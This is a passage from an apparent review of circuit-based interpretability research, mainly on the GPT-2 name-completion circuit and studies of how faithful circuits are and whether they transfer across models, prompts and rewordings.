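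A more extreme case came from prompts of the form "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". When Xu removed five heads in Pythia that attended somewhat more to the right city than to the wrong one, accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. Anyone who looked only at the attention patterns would probably have concluded that these heads helped the model answer correctly.

Xu slightly overstates the differences in concluding that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same leading kind of head with a similar effect. On the city task, previous-token heads were the leading kind in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them reduced performance by 32 and 38 points respectively. Each model was also a single training run, so some of the differences might appear between two runs of the same model. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time, whereas Mueller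 and colleagues measured 92%, so the results may also depend on details of the prompts.

The two studies also seem to disagree about Pythia 1B, where Tigges and colleagues found that name-copying heads contributed to the answer. The most likely reason is that the studies chose heads differently. Tigges and colleagues kept a head only if it behaved as expected and ablating it made the answer worse, so they would have excluded a head that had the right pattern but no useful effect. Their method is better for testing whether an algorithm is present, while Xu's is better for testing whether an attention pattern reliably indicates it. Xu also found that removing the heads for the right name and for the repeated name together made Pythia prefer the wrong name, so these heads did affect the answer.

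### Comparing numbers in six models

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". Four were Qwen models, and the others were Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The models had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and each answered at least 98% of the questions correctly.

The researchers swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, then patched in each head's original activation to see how much of the original answer it restored. In one Qwen model, two heads in layer 24 restored 37% and 20%, and no other head restored more than 7%. When they plotted the two main directions of variation in the residual stream, prompts with the answers "yes" and "no" were mixed before this layer and separate after it. They inferred that the two heads created the signal. The other Qwen models had one or two leading heads that seemed to do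 the same.

The prompts had begun to separate two layers before the leading head in Llama 3 and several layers before it in Gemma 2, so that head seemed to pass on an existing signal. Bhardia and colleagues concluded that the work was spread over many components in these models and that equal accuracy does not imply a shared circuit.

The evidence is stronger for Gemma than for Llama. Gemma's two best heads restored only 8% and 7%, so neither stood out. Llama's best head restored 23% and the next 9%, a wider gap than in the largest Qwen model, where the figures were 22% and 13%. The case for Llama therefore depends mostly on the plots, which show only two directions and could miss a signal in the others. The plots could also miss the same signal earlier in the Qwen models. A classifier trained on the whole residual stream and tested on new questions would be a better check.

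The Qwen results still show a risk in generalizing from small models to large ones. Someone who studied only the Qwen family would have found much the same circuit at four sizes, from 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and could easily have taken this as evidence about language models in general.

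## Testing the GPT-2 name-completion circuit on other prompts

Some of the comparisons between models used a task in which the model must finish a sentence with the right name. The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and traced its preference for "Mary" over "John" to 26 of its 144 attention heads. They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is its subject.

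Wang and colleagues chose the name-completion task because it is linguistically meaningful and has a solution simple enough to write down: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. Most earlier studies had explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated ones without much detail. Wang and colleagues wanted to show that a natural behaviour in a real language model could be explained in detail, and one success is enough to show that. But they also compared their circuit to a model organism in biology, which people can study to learn about other species. That comparison holds only if the circuit is informative about more than the prompts they used to find it.

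They built those prompts from 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". Each template had two versions, which differed in the order of the first two names. They filled the blanks from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects, all single tokens. The dataset can supply a huge number of sentences, but in every one, two names appear side by side and one of the two people then gives or says something to the other.

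### How often GPT-2 small gets the name right

Published success rates for this task range from 13% to more than 99%, so it is worth checking that the model performs the task reliably before trying to explain how.

| Study | Network | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | The right name has a higher logit than the wrong one | 99.3% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | GPT-2 small | The first word the model writes is the right name | 79.7% |
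| Xu | Probably another network of the same size | The right name has a higher logit than the wrong one | 57% |
| Xu | Probably another network of the same size | The right name is the most probable token | 13% |

Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right and wrong names, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's average probability was only 49%. Words such as "the" and "her" also make sense after "gave a drink to", and they take probability from both names.

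This explains much of the gap between the first two rows. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) counted it as a failure when the model continued a sentence with "the", even if it rated "Mary" far more likely than "John". Their prompts mattered too. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave away "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255, where its accuracy was 92.5%. The phrase doesn't fit the original templates, which have "a" before the object. When they drew new prompts with different random seeds, overall accuracy varied between 79.7% and 85.7%, and the failure rate on prompts with "the keys" never fell below 75%.

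The 57% is hard to explain by scoring or prompts, because Xu used the same measure as Wang and colleagues and a template almost identical to some of theirs. But in a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) lists "GPT-2 124M" as a network with GPT-2's design trained from scratch on a different dataset, FineWeb. The 57% and 13% appear under the same label, so they probably describe that network and not the one OpenAI released. If so, they do not conflict with the 99.3%, or with the 92% that Mueller and colleagues measured for GPT-2 small.

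GPT-2 small is therefore very reliable at choosing between the two names, but less reliable at producing a name at all. The logit difference measures only the choice. The ablation method also focuses on the choice, because Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. This removes information about which name appeared twice but keeps whatever is constant across the template, such as the fact that a name is due. The circuit thus explains how the model picks between Mary and John, given that it is about to name someone.

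### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They looked for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. Their technique, path patching, replaces a head's output only along its direct routes to a chosen later component and holds the other heads fixed. They sorted what they found into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
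|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Pass on the same position by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
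| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

The evidence for these roles varies. To test the name movers, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

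They also separated two signals in the output of the S-inhibition heads, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for the position where it first appeared. They patched in outputs from altered sentences and found that

logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T,

where P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. T works the same way for identity, and is 0 if the signal names somebody unrelated. With both signals correct, the formula gives 3.30. With only the position reversed, it gives −1.32, so the model would choose John. The model apparently relies more on where the repeated name was than on what it was, a detail that the simple three-step description omits.

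Other parts of the account are less well supported. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. They also left every MLP in place. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all the MLPs after the first together made the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads depend on MLPs whose contribution the study did not explain.

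### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The 26-head circuit's average logit difference was 3.10 with everything else in the graph ablated, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56 and above the usual target of 80%. But a simpler circuit, with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model, while the 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short. The simpler circuit would have been the better explanation if faithfulness were the only criterion.

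Wang and colleagues preferred the larger one because of a second criterion, completeness. Suppose a model has two separate pathways, each of which is enough to produce "Mary". A circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful, but would leave out half of the mechanism. To expose the omission, researchers can ablate the known pathway in both the circuit and the full model. The circuit fails and the model carries on. In general, for every set K of components in the circuit C, the gap

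|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, where F is the average logit difference and M is the full model.

Even counting only whole heads, the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, too many to test. The researchers first ablated random sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps between the circuit and the full model. The simpler circuit did noticeably worse on both tests. Then they built sets one component at a time, choosing each addition to make the gap as large as possible. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference, and the simpler circuit did about equally badly. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the sets had in common.

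The third criterion, minimality, requires every component to be useful. A head passes if ablating it has an effect once some other set of heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, but the test was lenient because the researchers could choose a different set for each head, and the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although the ablation should have badly damaged the model's ability to choose a name. Other heads had begun to raise the logit of the right name, and the negative name movers had become less negative, with one turning positive.

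The researchers added eight of the compensating heads to the circuit, using a cutoff they described as arbitrary. Only four closely resembled the ordinary name movers. Two attended equally to both names, and the other two attended mainly to the repeated name.

They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in language models trained without it. When they ablated one attention layer during the recall of facts, another layer made up for part of the loss, so the effect is not limited to names or to GPT-2.

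Compensation makes it harder to infer a component's importance from ablation. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.5, and other heads contribute an extra 1.8 when it is ablated. The total falls by only 0.2, so the head seems to supply about 6% of the effect, although it normally supplies more than half. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant, while a large drop is better evidence that it matters, since the rest of the model could not make up for the loss.

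Conversely, a backup head may seem essential after researchers have removed the name movers, even though it does little in the intact model. It belongs in the circuit if the circuit is meant to include everything that can produce the right name, but arguably not if the circuit is meant to explain how GPT-2 small normally produces it. Path patching helps identify the normal mechanism because it measures a head's direct effect, excluding any changes the head causes in other heads.

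### Sentences that repeat both names

If the model works by discarding repeated names, it should make more mistakes when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The prediction based on the circuit was correct and fairly specific, although the researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

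The result is also a problem for the three-step description. If the model discarded every repeated name, it would have no name left to choose, yet it still preferred the right name on more than three-quarters of the prompts.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined what happens to the circuit itself. They added either one or two sentences about Mary, such as "Mary was happy", and measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's:

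| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On these prompts, the original circuit still chose the right name confidently, while the full model became much less confident. The circuit is meant to reproduce the model's behaviour, and it failed to do so here, even though its accuracy alone could suggest that it had generalised very well.

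Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the ablations. In the full model, some of the heads that detect repetition respond to both the second "Mary" and the second "John", so the S-inhibition heads receive conflicting information about which name to suppress. The original circuit includes only the route from the second "John", because "Mary" was never repeated in the original templates. Ablating everything outside the circuit removed the conflicting information about "Mary". The circuit did better than the model because its S-inhibition heads then received only the information that "John" should be suppressed.

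They then searched for new circuits with the original method. All 26 heads were still involved, and they found no other heads important enough to add. Beyond the original 110 edges, the circuit needed 10 more for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. With these additions, faithfulness was 0.77 and 0.78, slightly below the usual target.

Nainani and colleagues concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is accurate for the heads, most of which kept their original functions. It is less accurate for the circuit as Wang and colleagues published it, which needed new edges before it resembled the model, and for the algorithm, which does not explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The order of the names may partly explain that choice. The model did better when "Mary" came first, and one previous-token head attended much more to whichever name came first.

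### The choices behind an ablation

The inflated scores on these prompts came from a decision about which routes to cut. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six such decisions that together define an ablation:

- the size of the components, such as whole heads or single neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or longer paths;
- the replacement value, such as zero, an average or the activation from another prompt;
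- whether to ablate at every token or only at certain ones;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

The paper compares several well-known circuit studies and finds that each differs from all the others in at least one of these respects. The 87% for the name circuit therefore depends on the particular ablation method as well as the circuit, and a score of 87% for another circuit might mean something quite different.

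The choice of tokens is especially important for the name circuit. Wang and colleagues treated each head at each position as a separate node, so the circuit could include a duplicate-token head at the second "John" but not at the second "Mary". If they had kept each head at every position, the circuit would probably have carried the information about "Mary" and behaved more like the model on the altered prompts, but it would have explained the original prompts less precisely.

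### The prompts on which the circuit does worst

An average of 87% could also hide prompts on which the circuit fails. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for these by comparing the circuit's whole output with the model's. Their measure was the KL divergence,

D = sum over tokens w of p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w)),

where p(w) is the probability the model gives to w and q(w) is the probability the circuit gives to it. D is zero if the two agree exactly, and large if the circuit gives little probability to tokens that the model favours.

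They combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones to make a million pairs. For the name circuit, D averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case. If D uses natural logarithms, as is usual, an average of 5.15 means the circuit typically gave the model's preferred tokens less than a hundredth of the probability the model gave them.

This test was much stricter than the one that gave a faithfulness of 87%, in two ways. KL divergence depends on the model's predictions for every token, including "the" and "her", whereas the logit difference depends only on those for the two names. The corrupted prompt could also differ from the clean one in its place and object, so the ablations introduced information about the wrong shop or gift as well as the wrong names. A circuit could do poorly on this test and still pick the right name.

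The worst cases are more informative than the average. Many involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, and this pattern was even clearer in earlier runs in which the researchers kept the corrupted prompt fixed. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. Their dataset contained only eight objects, so they may have missed other exceptions. Together with the failures on "the keys", the pattern suggests that the choice of object matters, although the templates are built on the assumption that it is neutral filler.

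The same method gave better results for a circuit that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Its average divergence was 2.09 and its maximum 5.31. Even in the ten worst cases, its most probable answer matched the model's. A circuit can therefore do well on this test.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many prompts a researcher would need in order to make a claim about rare failures. About 1,050 independent samples are enough to be 95% sure of an upper limit on the divergence for 99% of cases, if the researcher takes the limit from the 99.5th percentile of the sample. Like any estimate from a random sample, this limit applies only to prompts of the kind sampled.

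### Hypothesis tests and random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit has gone, the score of what remains is unrelated to the full model's score.
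- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers have added at random.

Researchers applied the three tests to six published circuits. Two had been written by hand into artificial networks, and both passed every test. The induction circuit passed the tests for independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed the one for minimality. The name-completion circuit and the circuit for predicting later years failed all three.

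Failing the independence test is more serious than failing the equivalence test. Equivalence is extremely strict. A circuit that scored 3.4 every time the model scored 3.5 would fail, because it would score lower on every prompt. The name circuit was already known to score 13% below the model on average, so its failure on equivalence adds little. Its failure on independence suggests that the rest of the model still carries information relevant to the task, which fits with the large gaps that Wang and colleagues found when they tested completeness.

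The minimality result does not necessarily contradict that of Wang and colleagues, because the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues' test allowed them to ablate other heads first to reveal a head's importance. Shi and colleagues removed edges from an otherwise intact circuit, where a backup head contributes little. Some of the unnecessary edges may well belong to backup heads.

An imperfect circuit can still be much more faithful than a random one, so Shi and colleagues also drew random subgraphs of the model and counted how often each published circuit was more faithful. If a circuit's true rate of winning were 90% or less, for example, its chance of beating all of 50 random subgraphs would be at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. They concluded that the published circuits were far from random.

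Beating random subgraphs shows that not just any subgraph would have done as well, but they are easy to beat because most of them are probably missing something essential. The 13-head circuit is a more useful comparison because it matched or beat the full circuit on faithfulness and did worse on completeness only in the easier tests.

The circuit for later years came out best in the search for bad cases but failed every ideal test. The search measures how far the circuit departs from the model on particular prompts, while the ideal tests can detect a consistent difference even if it is small, or a single edge that does nothing. A researcher could make the same circuit look very good or very bad by reporting only one kind of test.

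### A separate circuit for each prompt

All of these tests start from a circuit that represents an average over many prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traces the circuit for one prompt at a time. To explain why each important head attends to one token rather than another, the method breaks the head's input into many small signals, each from one earlier component, and removes the most influential ones until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the components that produced them.

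Franco and colleagues applied this method to the name task in GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and Gemma-2 2B. The circuits for individual prompts fell into clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended strongly on the order of the names, so "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" tended to produce different circuits. In Pythia, they depended on smaller changes of wording. The same attention heads could take part in different clusters but receive different signals, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name.

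The GPT-2 result fits earlier evidence. Wang and colleagues had found that the repeated name's position mattered more than its identity, and they suspected that the signal recorded the distance between the name's two mentions. Swapping the first two names changes that distance. Their dataset contained equal numbers of prompts in each order, so their single circuit may combine two variants that use the same heads somewhat differently.

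Franco and colleagues also translated the task and compared circuits in four languages. The models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language, and related languages had more similar circuits. Two prompts can therefore have less of the mechanism in common than a list of shared heads suggests.

These circuits are not directly comparable with the original one, because Franco and colleagues define an edge by its effect on attention, whereas Wang and colleagues started from its effect on the answer. Two prompts could therefore fall into different clusters because of differences that hardly affect which name the model chooses. Franco and colleagues found that ablating some of the signals often had a measurable effect on the answer, but the clusters alone do not show that the original circuit is unfaithful for either order of names.

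### The widest claim the evidence supports

The circuit cannot support a claim about indirect objects in general, although the name of the task suggests one. In "She gave the dog a bone", the dog is the indirect object, but no name is repeated, so the proposed algorithm, which discards the repeated name, does not apply. Even within the original kind of sentence, adding "Mary was happy" makes the published circuit behave differently from the model.

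A defensible version of the claim would be that, in OpenAI's released GPT-2 small, these 26 heads account for most of the average preference for the right name in one kind of short English sentence. These sentences introduce two people together, repeat one of their names, and then have that person give or say something to the other. The claim assumes that the MLPs are intact and that the next word should be a name. Because it is about an average, it allows for exceptions such as romantic gifts, and for variants that depend on the order of the names. It does not imply that these heads are the smallest or only set that would work.

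The evidence supports a somewhat wider claim about the heads than about the circuit. The same 26 heads remain involved when both names appear more than once, so researchers studying a new sentence of this kind have good reason to look at those heads first. They would still need to find out which edges connect the heads and whether other components have become important.

The study's original aim required much less than this. Wang and colleagues set out to show that people could trace a natural behaviour of a real language model to particular heads and work out roughly what those heads do. They succeeded, and their correct prediction about repeated names is some of the best evidence that they did, because an explanation that only fitted the original prompts could easily have led to a wrong prediction.

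## Whether rewording a task changes the circuit

The name-completion circuit needed new edges when Nainani and colleagues added a sentence about Mary. GPT-2 small may handle the longer prompts by a different mechanism, or it may use one mechanism throughout and the original search found only part of it. We can't tell which from a list of edges. Three groups studied this problem in 2026 and seem to have reached opposite answers. Two found that rewording a task often changes the circuit, while the third found that circuits can look quite different and still do the same work.

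### One circuit from two tasks

In their paper on data-driven circuit discovery, Rai and colleagues began with prompts that they had good reason to think a model processes differently. Some were sums, and the others tested entity binding, in which the model reads "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each task's circuit was almost useless on the other task's prompts. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on sums, and the arithmetic circuit scored below zero on entity-binding prompts.

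They then built a dataset with equal numbers of sums and box questions, and the usual search returned one circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on sums, the same as that of the circuit found on sums alone, and 0.70 on boxes, better than the 0.60 of the circuit found on boxes alone. Someone who saw only these scores would have no reason to suspect that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

This can happen because the search averages each edge's score over all the prompts. Suppose there are three edges:

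| Edge | Score on sums | Score on boxes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

If the circuit is limited to two edges, the search keeps A and B. A has most of the effect on sums and B has none, while the reverse is true on boxes, so the circuit is faithful to both tasks. However, it leaves out C, the only edge that both tasks use.

The real circuit had a similar composition. Of its edges, 15% were shared only with the arithmetic circuit, 55% only with the entity-binding circuit, and 28% with both. The remaining 2% were in neither.

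Averaging can also hide a mechanism that few prompts use. If boxes made up a tenth of the dataset, B's average would be 0.09 and C would replace it. The circuit could then fail on every box question and still have an average faithfulness of about 0.9. An edge that scored 0.9 on one task and −0.9 on the other would average zero if the tasks were equally common, and the search would drop it even though it mattered to both. In practice, though, a fairly small share of prompts can be enough for the circuit to work on them. In GPT-2 small, when name-completion prompts made up 30% of a mixture, the resulting circuit was 88% as faithful on them as a circuit found using only those prompts.

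When Rai and colleagues used edge attribution patching, a cruder scoring method, mixing produced this result in seven of nine pairs of tasks. In one of the two exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on sums and 0.08 on boxes, so the search had in effect found a circuit for sums alone. The result did not depend on approximate scores, because the researchers also saw it in GPT-2 small when they measured each edge's effect by ablating it.

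### Variants of a single task

Researchers may combine two versions of a task because they look the same to a person, even though the model handles them differently. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some changed the wording, for instance from "10 + 50 =" to "How much is 20 plus 40?". Others changed the number of people or boxes, the position of the box in question, or the names, so that Mary and John became Person X and Person Y.

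They compared variants that differed in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across three models. For each pair they found one circuit per variant, always keeping 5% of the model's edges, and tested each circuit on the other variant. Transfer from variant i to variant j failed if the shortfall

f(circuit j on prompts j) − f(circuit i on prompts j)

was larger than chance could easily explain. To estimate the role of chance, they repeatedly resampled the test prompts and recorded how much a circuit's score varied. The median allowance was 5.6 percentage points.

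| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways, but 101 of the 136 pairs came from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Every pair of sequence variants transferred both ways.

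One of the largest failures occurred in Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) on prompts that list eight boxes. On questions about the eighth box, the circuit found using those questions scored 0.93, while the circuit found using questions about the first box scored 0.27. These circuits keep or remove an edge at every position in the prompt at once. If the model had used the same edges wherever the box appeared in the list, the two circuits should have scored about the same.

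In the other direction, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, compared with 0.80 for the first-box circuit. This counts as successful transfer under the researchers' rule, which penalises only shortfalls. A circuit found on prompts with eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two. A circuit that scores well above 1 does not reproduce the model's behaviour, as with the name-completion circuit on repeated names. A rule that also penalised such scores would have counted some of these transfers as failures.

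A pair of task variants is hard to interpret when their circuits transfer in only one direction. One circuit may contain everything in the other and more, or the two may only partly overlap. One variant may also be harder for the model. GPT-2 small was right on about 99% of ordinary name prompts but only 61% of those with three people, so a circuit could be less faithful on the three-person prompts even if the mechanism hasn't changed.

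The seven pairs that failed both ways are better evidence. The change from names to letters was among them in all three models. Some of the other failures were narrow, such as a shortfall of 5.9 points against an allowance of 5.3. The allowance also covers only chance variation in the test prompts, not the possibility that a second search on fresh prompts from the same variant would find a somewhat different circuit.

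### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before averaging. For each prompt, they score every edge and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total score. They compress each set into 20 numbers, group prompts with similar numbers using a standard clustering algorithm, and search for a circuit in each group. In the three-edge example, sums would go into one group and boxes into another, so A and B would no longer be in the same circuit.

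Grouping prompts this way worked well on mixtures of different tasks, where every group contained prompts from only one task. It also worked well on the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction. All the name prompts, and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts, fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with about 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, circuits from different groups clearly worked on different variants. Random groups produced a visible division between variants in two pairs.

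For the other 129 pairs, sorting the prompts was not consistently better than splitting them at random. When Rai and colleagues sorted variants of a single task, they also set the number of groups themselves, because the automatic method made too many. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset would not know the right number. The groups are therefore best treated as hypotheses, as Rai and colleagues do.

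### Three kinds of variance

Circuits can vary for reasons that have nothing to do with wording. Wu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of variance:

- resampling variance, when researchers draw new prompts from the same templates and find a different circuit;
- rephrasing variance, when they reword the prompts and find a different circuit;
- sample-wise variance, when one circuit is much more faithful on some prompts than on others.

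Resampling variance comes partly from the search method. EAP-IG, a common method, gradually changes the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and records how sensitive the output is to each activation along the way. It then multiplies the average sensitivity by the activation's total change. For example, an activation might grow by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, while the sensitivity is 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or about 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average sensitivity of 2/3 and gets about 1.11, so it would rank this edge above another whose true effect is 1.

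Wu and colleagues propose a method, CEAP, that multiplies the two quantities at each step and then adds the products, which gives 0.67. They compared circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. The gain was mainly in stability, since CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful.

According to Wu and colleagues, sample-wise variance is largely harmless because it comes from the denominator of the faithfulness score. Suppose going from the corrupted prompt to the clean one raises the model's preference for the right verb by 0.02 on one prompt and 0.50 on another, while the circuit produces changes of 0.10 and 0.40. Dividing the circuit's change by the model's gives a faithfulness of 5 on the first prompt and 0.8 on the second, although the circuit's error is slightly larger on the second (0.10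 versus 0.08). In their tests, the extreme scores came mostly from prompts on which the model's preference hardly changed.

They recommend dividing the circuit's total effect by the model's total effect, which gives (0.10 + 0.40) / (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.96. This stops one tiny denominator from dominating the result. But the circuit's effect was larger than the model's on one prompt and smaller on the other, so adding the effects cancels most of the error.

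Variation between rewordings is a more serious problem. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, which used various templates. The templates formed two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none between groups. They also found differences between templates when the task was completing a name or choosing a later year, and when they used a small Pythia model. This fits with the clusters of prompts that Franco and colleagues found in the name task.

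Wu and colleagues argue that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal" because there is no limit to the number of templates. If so, researchers who adjust a circuit to change a model's behaviour cannot be sure how the model will respond to a request worded in a new way.

They also asked whether a sparse model, in which training has set most weights to zero, would have to reuse one circuit for every template. In models trained on code, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, perhaps because fewer parts were available to form circuits. On one task, closing a quotation, circuits overlapped more across templates in ordinary models than in any of the sparse models.

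These results do not fully support the pessimistic conclusion, because an unlimited number of templates need not require an unlimited number of circuits. In GPT-2 small, the agreement templates fell into only two groups. If new templates kept falling into the same two, a pair of circuits might cover the task fairly well. But researchers cannot rule out a third group that appears only with a template they have not tried.

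Some of these templates may also call for different computations. After "The teachers the parent", the verb has to agree with the last word. After "The senators like to watch television shows and", it has to agree with a word near the beginning. A person would call both of these agreement, but the second requires the extra step of carrying the number of "senators" forward.

Most of the evidence from Wu and colleagues concerns which edges the circuits share. They report one test of whether a circuit works on another template, using those two prompts, whose circuits shared only 13% of their combined edges. The circuits transferred fairly well in one direction and very badly in the other. After "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the right verbs 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones, but with the other prompt's circuit, the wrong verbs led by 22 points. In the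 other direction, the right verbs led by 35 points in the full model and by 26 with the borrowed circuit.

### Different edges that do the same work

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues argued in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that circuits with different edges may perform the same computation. They kept the task and the prompt layout fixed and changed only how common the words were. In their main task, the model reads five random words, a target word and ten unrelated words. The five words then appear again, and the model has to produce the target.

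They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to their frequency. In each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they found three circuits per condition, each from a new set of prompts, for a total of 75. Their search method removed an edge whenever doing so barely changed the model's output.

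At first the circuits seemed to specialise. In every model, circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer bands got 92% of answers right on the more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands got only 72% right on the rarer ones. Taken alone, these results could suggest that the model had different mechanisms for rare and common words.

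Bayat Makou and colleagues then looked for a core set of edges shared across the five conditions. The edges that appeared in all five recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. But the edges that appeared in at least three recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters.

One explanation is redundancy. If either of two routes can carry the same information, the search might keep route A in three conditions and route B in the other two. Every condition then has a route, but the edges common to all five include neither. The edges found in most conditions include route A, which is enough to carry the information. Méloux and colleagues had shown by exhaustive search that even tiny networks can contain many circuits that work equally well, and something similar seems to happen in these much larger networks.

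The most informative test concerned edges that appeared in only one condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the core shared by all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy on each band. They then calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition.

An edge specialised for rare words should help mainly with rare words, so the ratio of its accuracy gain on other conditions to its gain on its own condition should be low. In the largest model, the edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 0.97. The smallest model had the lowest ratio, 0.81. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03, so the gain did not come merely from making the circuit bigger.

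Repeating the search within one band also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges from three such searches appeared in all three circuits. Much of the structural variation was therefore unrelated to word frequency. But across the models, circuits did about as well on another search's test prompts as on their own.

The researchers also ran a test that did not use circuits. They took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt from one band and put it into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is limited evidence about the mechanism, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the answer may already be in place. If it is, swapping it would work however the model had arrived at it.

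### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

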